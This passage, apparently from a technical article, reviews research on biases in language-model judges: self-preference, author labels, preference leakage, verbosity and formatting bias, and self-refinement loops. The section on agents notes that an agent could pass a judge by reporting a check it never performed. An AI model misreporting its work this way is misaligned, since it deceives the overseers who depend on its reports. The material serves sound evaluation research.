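If judges favour their own text because they recognise it, hiding who wrote it should reduce the preference. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason for it. A judge then compared two of these answers, one right and one wrong, in both orders. When the judge's own answer was the wrong one, the judge was more likely to pick that answer if it also identified the answer as its own (correlation 0.63).

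The disguise was very light. A different model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. In a check on 500 examples, human raters found no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. The table shows the results for four of the nine judges:

| Judge | Picked the right answer over its own wrong one (%) | Identified its own answer (%) | Change in overall accuracy (points) |
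| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 to 33.5 | 8.3 to 7.1 | −0.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8 to 32.2 | 67.0 to 65.9 | +2.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3 to 31.4 | 76.2 to 72.9 | +2.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 to 63.9 | 46.2 to 42.8 | +0.1 |

All four judges got better at rejecting their own errors, but only slightly. Three still picked their own wrong answer about two times in three. Mistral Small improved the most, even though it hardly ever recognised its own answers even before the disguise, which is hard to explain if the disguise works only by preventing recognition.

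By making the judge's own answer look less familiar, the disguise may also lead the judge to reject that answer when it is right. Accuracy across all the pairs rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest. Mahbub and Feng altered only the judge's own answer. A developer would probably want to treat both answers alike, which they did not test.

A similar disguise helped with code, though less consistently. A separate model rewrote the judge's failed program in a different style without changing what the program did. When GPT-4o had written the working program, Llama 3.3 70B picked it 39% of the time before the rewriting and 50% afterwards. Llama 3.1 70B stayed at 37%. These percentages are consistent with each judge having made only about 40 comparisons.

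Recognition and self-preference both increased when Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, which put both answers in the judge's own style. They had expected this more thorough disguise to work better, because style could no longer reveal the author. On the support desk, the judge's answer might be "She needs it by 16 June" and the rival's "The customer requires a repair no later than 14 June". After paraphrasing, the rival's answer reads "She needs it by 14 June". The answers now differ only in the date, and a judge that has misread the ticket will choose 16 June.

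### Preferring predictable text

A judge could favor its own writing without recognizing it, simply because the text is what it would have expected. The usual measure of this is perplexity. For a response of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ to a prompt $x$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge gives to each token in turn. If the judge gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and if it gives each 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. Models naturally find their own output more predictable than other text, because they write by choosing tokens they consider probable.

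Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for this effect in conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people chose between two models' responses. They sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two responses, and compared how often judges and humans picked each one. Four of the six judges, including both versions of the open-weight model Vicuna, favoured the more predictable response more strongly than humans did. At the same difference in perplexity, those four picked their own responses about as often as other models' responses, so authorship seemed to have no effect on their choices beyond predictability.

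The main gap in this evidence is GPT-4. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain its perplexities, so they could not test their explanation on it, even though it had by far the strongest self-preference of the eight judges whose bias they measured. When humans preferred GPT-4's response, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other model's response, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. In the cases the researchers examined by hand, the disagreement was often about style. Asked to list blue items, GPT-4 began by explaining that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

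Familiarity could also explain why the synonyms worked. Replacing two words makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, so the judge may have favored its answer less even if it had never recognized that answer as its own. That would fit the result for Mistral Small. But familiarity alone does not explain the paraphrasing result. Putting the rival's answer into the judge's own words should have made it more predictable, and so more attractive, yet the judges rejected it more often.

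Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several judges and giving each one less weight on texts that are especially predictable to it. They did not test this, and it would require access to token probabilities, which they could not get for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Predictable text may be better in ways that the human votes only partly captured. An experiment that changed perplexity while holding quality fixed would be more convincing than sorting existing responses.

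### Telling the judge who wrote the text

A developer can create a bias by labelling a text as the model's own, as in the prompt "Here is your summary. Score it from 1 to 7." Chae and colleagues measured the effect of such labels. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then scored the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. Every selection came from the same list, so wording could not reveal which model had made it. The models' choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

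Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points on the seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. Some judges may still favour their own selections while others underrate theirs, because an analysis that let the effect vary between judges found substantial differences.

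The label experiment used pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored about equally when it didn't know the author. The judge scored each selection again with the label "your own selection" and with the label "another language model". The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on average with the first label. Who had actually made it had no measurable effect, so a false label worked as well as a true one. The table shows how each label changed a selection's average score compared with no label:

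| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

To reduce this bias, a developer should remove author labels altogether instead of attributing everything to someone else. Eight of the ten judges scored selections significantly lower when they were labelled as another model's than when they had no label. If an evaluation loop labels the old output as the judge's own and the revised output as another model's, a good revision could lose because of the labels alone. Reversing the labels could make a useless revision look like an improvement.

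Judges may also react to a model's reputation when they see its name. Chae and colleagues used anonymous labels to avoid this, citing an earlier study in which the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model was judging.

The label effect was weaker but still present in a more realistic task. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and a separate model rewrote them all in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. Chae and colleagues did not test labels on questions with definite right answers, where labels may have less influence on the verdict.

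These results fit an earlier experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, who swapped the author labels on pairs of news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then reversed their preference on XSUM, favouring whichever summary was labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2. Removing labels is easy, so it is worth doing even if they don't always have an effect. Hiding who wrote an answer is harder when a model reviews it in the conversation where it wrote it, which is one reason to use separate review sessions.

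### Judges that share training with the author

A judge would still have the preferences it learned in training even if every label were removed and the style disguised. The model that wrote the text may have learned the same preferences, even if a different company built it. Developers often train a small model (the student) on text written by a larger one. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the larger model favors its students when it acts as judge. This matters for evaluation loops that fix a target model by fine-tuning it, because the training examples may come from a model related to the judge.

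They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The larger models then judged the students against each other on two benchmarks of open-ended requests. For students $i$ and $j$, with $w_{ij}$ as the win rate that judge $j$ gives student $i$, the leakage score is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii} - \bar{w}_i}{\bar{w}_i} + \frac{w_{jj} - \bar{w}_j}{\bar{w}_j}\right)$$

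where $\bar{w}_i$ is student $i$'s average win rate from the two judges. Suppose GPT-4o says its student wins 60% of comparisons with Gemini's student, while Gemini says GPT-4o's student wins only 40%. Each student then gets 60% from its own teacher and 50% on average, so the score is 20%.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the scores were 23.6% with one type of student and 27.9% with the other. For Llama and Gemini, they were 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, they were only −0.1% and 1.7%, so the two judges hardly differed in how they treated each other's students. They may favour similar text even though they come from different companies. If so, replacing a GPT-4o judge with Llama would change very little, even though it would look like an independent check.

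Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relationship | Average leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

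More distantly related models showed less bias, as expected if the judge's preferences pass to the student through the training data. However, the older series may have scored low because weaker judges choose more randomly. The bias in the second row is more worrying because it persisted through an intermediate model. A developer who downloads a model trained on another model's output may be unable to tell which judges it descends from.

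The training method also mattered. Students that imitated the larger model's answers had a leakage score of 23.6%, compared with 5.2% for students that learned from its choices between pairs of answers. Showing a student a few sample answers in its prompt produced no leakage. When Li and colleagues mixed human-written text or output from other models into the training data, the bias fell as the judge's share of the text shrank, but there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

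Recognition does not seem to explain this bias, because the judges were no better than chance at identifying their own students' answers. A small classifier trained for the task could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers contained traces of their origin. The judges may respond to these traces without identifying the author. In a later experiment, having another model remove the characteristic style from the answers cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the reductions were smaller, from 18.8% to about 14.5%.

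An unrelated judge is the natural remedy for this kind of bias. But the leakage score compares two judges with each other, not with an independent standard of quality, so it cannot show which is more accurate. A developer choosing a replacement judge should therefore test it on cases with known answers as well as check who made it.

### Warnings, calibration and second looks

A developer may not know which of the four causes applies, or may have only one suitable judge. Several remedies don't depend on the cause. Li and colleagues tried five of them on pairs of answers that humans had already compared. In each pair, one answer came from a model such as Vicuna or Alpaca, which had learned from the GPT family's output. They measured the remaining bias as

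$$\text{error bias} = \frac{\text{student picked, other better}}{\text{other better}} - \frac{\text{other picked, student better}}{\text{student better}}$$

with human votes deciding which answer was better. A judge that makes mistakes equally often in both directions scores zero.

| Remedy | Error bias (points) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17.8 |
| Debiasing instruction in the prompt | 18.3 |
| Reasoning step by step | 15.6 |
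| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Auto-calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Only contextual calibration, which adjusts the judge's scores using a separate set of examples, made a large difference. Li and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. The large effect makes sense if the bias is stable, because a developer can then measure and subtract it. But a correction calculated for one judge and one kind of answer may be wrong for another, and in an evaluation loop the answers change every round.

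The instruction's failure is less surprising if the judge has no information that it is related to the student. Instructions can work better when they specify what the judge should look for. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested this on seven other biases, such as favouring the first answer or one that cites authorities. They did not test self-preference, so their results show only what a warning or a second look can achieve in principle.

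In one test, a wrong answer came with an invented citation and the right answer had none. Asked what happens to a phone left charging past 100%, one answer said that nothing in particular happens, while the other cited a fictional 2021 paper documenting that the phone dies. Yin and colleagues compared a judge's normal verdicts with two remedies. One warned the judge about the bias in advance. The other was a second pass, in which the judge examined its own verdict for signs of the bias and then decided again. The table gives the percentage of right answers chosen:

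| Judge | Normal prompt | Warning in advance | Second pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |

Across all seven biases, the second pass improved on the normal prompt in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. With Claude Opus 4.6, it also worked fairly well when the prompt referred to "any systematic bias" without naming one, though the gains were usually smaller.

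These gains may partly reflect how the researchers built the tests. The invented citation always accompanied the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. On real answers, where citations often support a true claim, the same suspicion could lead a judge to reject correct answers. A fairer test of a warning against self-preference would need cases where the judge's own answer is right as well as cases where it is wrong.

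The second pass could also fail if the judge defends its earlier verdict. To check this, Yin and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 either that the verdict under review was its own or that it came from a different model. Accuracy after the review differed between the two conditions by at most 0.8 percentage points for any bias. In the label experiment, by contrast, the closely related Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher scores to work labeled as its own. But in that experiment Chae and colleagues labeled creative work with no right answer, whereas Yin and colleagues labeled verdicts, mostly on questions that had one. A label may be enough to shift a score on a seven-point scale but not to change a choice between a true claim and a false one.

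In a second pass, a judge can also justify its original choice despite knowing the facts that contradict it, and the control does not address this weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 of the citation questions wrong at first. The second pass corrected 28 of them, while the advance warning corrected 62. One question it missed was what link a paper by Andrew Wakefield had confirmed between vaccines and autism. The judge had picked an answer stating that Wakefield documented such a link. In its review, it noted that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing, but it still found no bias because the answer was relevant to the question.

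### Why blind judges still approve their own mistakes

None of these methods removes the bias completely, because a judge can agree with its own answer without knowing who wrote it. Suppose a ticket mentions a delivery on 16 June and a market on 14 June, and the target model mistakes the delivery date for the deadline. If the same model judges the answer, it may well make the same mistake. It would then approve "16 June" even if the answer came from another model and had no label or familiar wording.

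Mahbub and Feng tried to separate this kind of agreement from a preference for familiar style. They paired the rival's correct option with a reason written by the judge, and the judge's wrong option with a reason written by the rival. The three stronger judges chose the correct option more often than before, so they sometimes abandoned their own answer when the rival's came with an explanation they had written. The two weaker judges did worse. Style and agreement both influence verdicts, so removing one influence leaves the other. The stronger judges may also have corrected themselves because writing a reason for the right option produced a good argument for it.

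Removing this agreement altogether would be undesirable, because a judge can only reject a wrong answer by comparing it with what it takes to be right. Mahbub and Feng instead suggest keeping judges from relying too heavily on their prior beliefs. A developer could do this by giving the judge information it did not produce itself, such as a reference answer or the result of running a program.

Another way to bring in outside information is to take a majority vote from a panel of judges, which Mahbub and Feng rank among the most effective options. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose five judges each approve 20% of bad summaries. If their errors are independent, a majority will approve about 6%. But suppose all five judges approve the same 10% of bad summaries, perhaps because the models learned from similar data, and their remaining errors are independent. A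 majority will then approve about 11%, and adding more such judges cannot bring this below 10%.

Judges on real panels share errors, which is partly why the five-judge vote that Pombal, Rei and Martins tried did not eliminate the bias toward GPT-5's code. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of judge panels, cites evidence that judges also favor models that behave like them, so choosing judges from different companies may not be enough to avoid shared errors.

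Before relying on a panel of judges, a developer can check whether they make the same errors by testing them on outputs with known faults, such as 100 summaries that give the wrong deadline. If two judges each miss 20 and their errors are independent, they should both miss the same summary only about four times. If they miss 15 of the same summaries, the second judge adds little, even if a different company built it.

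## Preference for long and heavily formatted answers

Judge models from different companies may share a preference for long or heavily formatted answers. Verbosity bias is the tendency to rate longer answers higher than their quality warrants.

A longer answer can deserve a higher rating. Adding "by 14 June" to a support-ticket summary makes it longer and better, so a judge that prefers the longer version is rewarding completeness. Adding "The customer would appreciate a prompt resolution of this matter" makes the summary longer but tells the staff nothing new, so a preference for that version is verbosity bias. A judge that strongly prefers the same words arranged under the headings "Problem", "Steps tried" and "Request" has a formatting bias, unless the headings help the staff.

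To measure verbosity bias, researchers need to know how much the extra length should raise an answer's rating. They can write pairs of answers in which the extra words add nothing, so an unbiased judge would rate both equally, or they can take ordinary answers and check whether judges choose the longer one more often than people do. The second method is more realistic, but it treats any preference people have for length as correct.

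### From repeated lists to length-controlled win rates

In their 2023 study of model judges, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, then inserted the rephrased items before the originals, so every point in the list appeared twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in only two.

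GPT-4 could evidently detect blatant repetition, but length can influence a judge in subtler ways. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the model's score is its win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, against its own standard answers after instructing it to be either concise or verbose. It won 22.9% of the time when concise and 64.3% when verbose. Some of this difference may reflect better answers, but a developer could apparently gain many points just by asking a model to write more.

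Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's choices:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's on instruction $x$.

- $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline.
- $\Delta L$ is how much longer the model's answer is, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference.
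- $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the judge's choice. The $\tanh$ function levels off, so making a very long answer even longer has little further effect.
- $\psi\,\gamma_x$ allows for the difficulty of the instruction, which may affect the two models differently.

Dubois and colleagues fit the regression, set the length term to zero, and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions. This estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long.

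For a simplified example, suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and $\phi$ is 0.4. The length term is 0.4 × tanh(1), or about 0.3. A win rate of 60% corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.105, and converting this back to a probability gives

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.105}} \approx 0.53$$

The win rate falls to about 53%, so most of the model's lead came from length.

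With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for verbose ones. The correction also raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and the human votes in Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

The regression cannot distinguish padding from completeness, though. If a model wins comparisons because its summaries include the deadline, which also makes them longer, the regression may attribute some of those wins to length and give the model less credit than it deserves. The regression also has no term for formatting.

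### Padding and markdown in newer judges

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on length and formatting separately. For length, Soumik used 50 pairs, each with an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long that was meant to add no new facts. For formatting, each pair had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text. An unbiased judge would call all of these ties, so the bias score is

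$$b = P(\text{picks the longer or formatted answer}) - P(\text{picks the other answer})$$

| Judge | Length bias | Formatting bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama's length bias of +0.44 means that the padded answer won 72% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter answer, with a score of −0.12, but it chose that answer only six more times than the longer one. In the exact paired test, a difference of six would be significant only if Claude had never chosen the longer answer. The result is therefore better evidence that Claude did not reward padding than that it prefers short answers.

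Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and each of the five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of pairs. These cuts were large, so the judges might still miss a small omission, such as a single date.

An earlier analysis mistakenly recorded whether the judge picked the first or second answer instead of the shorter or longer one. Because the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 padded pairs, the analysis seemed to show that all five judges preferred short answers. In the corrected figures, three of them clearly lean toward long ones.

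Soumik describes formatting bias as larger than length bias in every judge, but Llama's scores show a slightly larger length bias. The other four judges had a larger formatting bias, and Claude Sonnet 4 and the two Gemini models preferred formatted answers very strongly. Headings and lists can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for them could be reasonable. To check this, two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other judges 73% to 97%. The sample is small, but a judge that picks markdown nearly every time is unlikely to be responding only to readability.

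Having judges reason step by step reduced the formatting bias from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. No strategy reduced length bias in all the judges. One strategy combined reasoning with a rubric and ran each comparison in both orders. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts on ordinary answers from 58.0% to 69.5%, but the judge's formatting bias also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. A developer who measured only agreement with people would have missed that the bias was still there.

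### How judges differ from people

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with people on ordinary answers in seven languages. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of model answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve judges then compared the same pairs on the same criteria, with the answers in each pair shown in both orders. The newest judges were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so neither this study nor Soumik's tested a judge released in 2026.

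The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people chose it 60.2% of the time, with ties counting as half. Ten of the twelve judges favored longer answers more than people did. The averages include three small models that often failed to give a valid verdict, so the last column leaves them out:

| Language | People chose the longer answer (%) | Judges chose it (%) | Difference without the three small models (points) |
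| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 53.9 | 61.4 | +8.2 |
| French | 60.5 | 63.6 | +5.2 |
| Hindi | 77.0 | 74.2 | +0.4 |
| Norwegian | 52.7 | 61.6 | +9.7 |
| Spanish | 53.6 | 62.5 | +10.8 |
| Urdu | 63.9 | 72.1 | +10.7 |
| Yoruba | 59.5 | 58.8 | +0.5 |

The Hindi results show why the human baseline matters. Judges chose the longer answer more often in Hindi than in any other language, but so did the annotators, so the judges favored longer answers almost no more than the annotators did. The differences between languages may have causes other than language, since the English answers came mostly from older models and the annotators were different people.

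The excess also varied by criterion. It was 1.4 points for relevance, where people often preferred the longer answer too, but 6.2 points for both truthfulness and safety. People called 94.6% of the pairs a tie on safety. When people called a tie on any criterion but a judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Judges may use length to decide when they see no other difference.

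Small differences in length hardly mattered. For overall quality, the excess was −0.2 points when the answers differed in length by less than 25%, and 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. This suggests that adding a date to a summary carries little risk of an undeserved gain, but a fix that doubles the summary's length needs closer checking.

Mikhailov and colleagues caution that length and content vary together in these answers, so verbosity alone may not account for the judges' excess preference for longer ones. This may explain why the two studies disagree about Claude Sonnet 4, which leaned slightly toward short answers in Soumik's test but favored longer ones 6.6 points more than people did in PRIMEAPE. A judge could give no credit for empty padding and still overvalue extra material that has some content. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, strongly preferred Soumik's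 padded answers but favored longer ones only 2.8 points more than people did in PRIMEAPE.

The human comparisons also have weaknesses. One person annotated each PRIMEAPE pair and another reviewed the result, so it is unclear how often two annotators would have agreed. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations that generally needed more than ten raters per example to capture the range of human opinion. Having few raters affects an average over 2,205 pairs less than any single verdict, but it weakens Soumik's check, which used two people and 30 pairs.

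### When length looks like self-preference

PRIMEAPE (Mikhailov et al.) also measured self-preference while trying to account for preferences that judges share, such as for longer answers. It calculated how much more a judge favored a related model's answers than people did, and subtracted the same difference for six control judges from other model families. Nine of the twelve pairs of judge and related model still showed a self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points.

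The controls remove a judge's preference for length only to the extent that they share it, and some judges differed a lot from them. GPT-4 wrote the shortest English answers of the five models. GPT-4o mini favored long English answers 14.5 points more than people did and marked GPT-4's answers down by 7.0 points. GPT-5 favored long English answers 4.4 points less than people did and favored GPT-4's answers by 11.0 points, the largest preference in the study. In the other six languages, GPT-4o mini wrote the longest answers and favored its own by 10.0 points. Length could partly explain all three results.

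A preference for long answers is a much less likely explanation for why Claude Sonnet 4 favored answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points. Those answers were among the shortest in each language, and Claude Sonnet 4 usually preferred longer answers than people did.

### How a fix can win without repairing anything

Many proposed fixes make the output longer or more structured, for example by adding a caveat, a list of steps or a heading for each part. At the support desk, a proposer might respond to the missing deadlines by telling the model to use headings and end with a note about timing. The new summaries look more careful, with sections for the problem, the steps tried and the request, but they still omit the deadline and end with "Staff should check the ticket for any time constraints."

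If the judge had the formatting bias that Soumik measured in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the bias carried over to these summaries, the new prompt would win 88% of comparisons even if it fixed no deadlines. McNemar's test would not reveal the bias, because it only tests whether the result could be due to chance, and 88 wins and 12 losses are very unlikely to arise by chance.

A judge that marks down long answers might reject a good fix because it needs extra words, such as a warning that a medicine interacts with alcohol.

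With agents, a fix can raise the score by changing what the agent reports but not what it does. ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？* describes tests at Google in which a judge read only the agent's final answer. In a test with 11 prompts, the judge failed three runs that had met the criteria. For instance, an agent may check a command's syntax before running it, as the criteria require, but never mention the check. Telling it to report the check would then turn a fail into a pass. An agent that reported a check it had never made might also pass. To address this, Google gave the judge the record of tool calls and commands.

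### Checking a judge with padded and shortened answers

A developer can find out what a judge is rewarding by changing the fault and the presentation separately. For the support desk, this takes four versions of each summary. These are invented average scores out of 10:

| | Short, plain text | Longer, with headings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline missing | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Deadline stated | 6.5 | 8.5 |

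The fix above changed the summaries from short and plain to long and formatted, which raised the score from 5.0 to 7.0 even though the deadline was still missing. Adding the deadline without changing the format would have raised it by only 1.5 points. Including the deadline does affect this judge's score, but presentation affects it more. To decide whether a fix works, the developer should compare summaries of the same length and format, or have a checker search for the date.

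A model other than the judge should write the padded versions, in case the judge favors its own text, and a person should check that the padding adds no useful information. Each version should appear first equally often, so that a preference for position isn't mistaken for a preference for length. The shortened versions should leave out only one important detail, because cutting a large part of the answer makes the test too easy.

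Soumik recommends that developers who know a judge is biased either convert answers to a common format before judging or tell the judge to ignore formatting. Soumik compared nine strategies but tested neither of these on its own, so it is unclear how well they work. A common format would also hide real differences if the task calls for a table or a numbered procedure.

More evidence supports reasoning before the verdict. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has superficially appealing features, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87%. Judging each pair in both orders and calling a tie when the verdicts differed lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar from 73.4% to 62.3%, because it turned many correct verdicts into ties. That precaution can therefore reduce accuracy when one answer is clearly better.

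### Would Google's audit catch these biases?

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing model judges. The guidance recommends testing whether a judge scores the same output consistently, measuring the judge's agreement with human experts, and using several judges, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). As Lagonsin describes them, none of these steps varies an answer's length while keeping its content fixed.

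Repeated scoring can reveal a vague rubric if the scores vary, but it would not reveal a consistent bias, such as a judge giving a padded summary an inflated 8 out of 10 every time.

For agreement with experts, Google recommends a measure that corrects for chance. A common one is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the judge and the experts agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each of them approves an answer. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

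Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference with lenient judges. Ahmed, Sahai and Leong, in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The models accepted over 96% of correct feedback but caught less than 25% of incorrect feedback. If 90% of the feedback in a test set is correct, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% will agree with the experts 89% of the time. But chance alone would produce 85% agreement, so its kappa is only about 0.25. Kappa does not show why the judge and the experts disagree, however, and a test set in which good answers are also long would hide a length bias.

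Google also suggests giving each criterion to a separate judge, so that polished writing does not raise the score for accuracy. This seems sensible, especially since *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found that many widely used judges do not faithfully follow their scoring scheme. In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues found that asking about each criterion separately changed agreement with people very little on average, and lowered it for every judge when the judges also had to explain their verdicts. They used the same model for every criterion, so using different models might work better.

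Using several models does little to correct a bias they share, as Ding (2026) warns in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. In PRIMEAPE, the five best judges agreed with one another much more than with people (kappa of 0.46 versus 0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator gave a different one. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

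A second judge therefore helps more with some biases than with others. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4 reacted differently to Soumik's padded answers, so a disagreement between them could alert a developer to padding. Both favored markdown, so they would probably agree that a reformatted summary was better even if it still had no deadline.

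## Self-preference when a model criticises and revises its own work

Many loops have no second judge at all. The same model writes a summary, criticizes it, revises it and decides whether the revision is better. There is a simple argument that such a loop will report more progress than it makes:

1. One model writes the fix and grades it.
2. Models favor their own text when they grade.
3. Nothing outside the loop corrects the grade.
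4. Therefore the scores rise by more than the quality does.

The conclusion needs one more assumption. If a judge's score is the sum of quality $Q$ and bias $b$, the gain that the loop reports for a revision is

$$S(\text{new}) - S(\text{old}) = \big[Q(\text{new}) - Q(\text{old})\big] + \big[b(\text{new}) - b(\text{old})\big]$$

If a model scores everything it writes one point too high, both the draft and the revision get the extra point, so the measured improvement doesn't change. Self-preference exaggerates the improvement only if the bias is larger for the revision than for the draft.

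Self-preference can grow when another model writes the draft. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests to agents, GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge on the panel, but it scored its own runs 0.83 points higher, relative to other models' runs, than the other judges did. If GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote a weaker model's summary and graded both versions, a bonus of that size would look like improvement. The bonus would cancel out if it revised its own summary, unless each revision also moved closer to the kind of text it scores highly.

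### One model in every role

*Self-Refine* (2023) uses three prompts to have a single model write an answer, give feedback on it, and revise it using that feedback. The model repeats the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition, without any training. On the support ticket, the model might write the summary, respond to the feedback prompt with "The customer's deadline is missing", and then add the date.

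In one of Self-Refine's tests, the model had to write a text that used every word on a long list. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that the feedback prompt explained this requirement better than the first prompt did. They reran the test with the original prompts, and then with a clearer first prompt of their own:

| First prompt | First answer | After self-correction |
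| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, as first reported | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| Clearer prompt | 81.8 | 75.1 |

The gains in the first two rows were real, since a program can check which words appear. But a clear instruction achieved more in one call to the model than self-correction did in seven, and applying self-correction to the better answers made them worse. A developer whose summaries omit deadlines should try asking for deadlines in the original prompt before adding a round of self-criticism.

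### Scores that rise without better work

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how bias changes as a model revises its own work. They ran six models, including GPT-4, through up to ten rounds of revision on translation, math and the word-list task. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the version before. Their measure of bias is the average difference between the model's score for its output, $\hat{\theta}_i$, and the true score, $\theta_i$:

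$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i\right)$$

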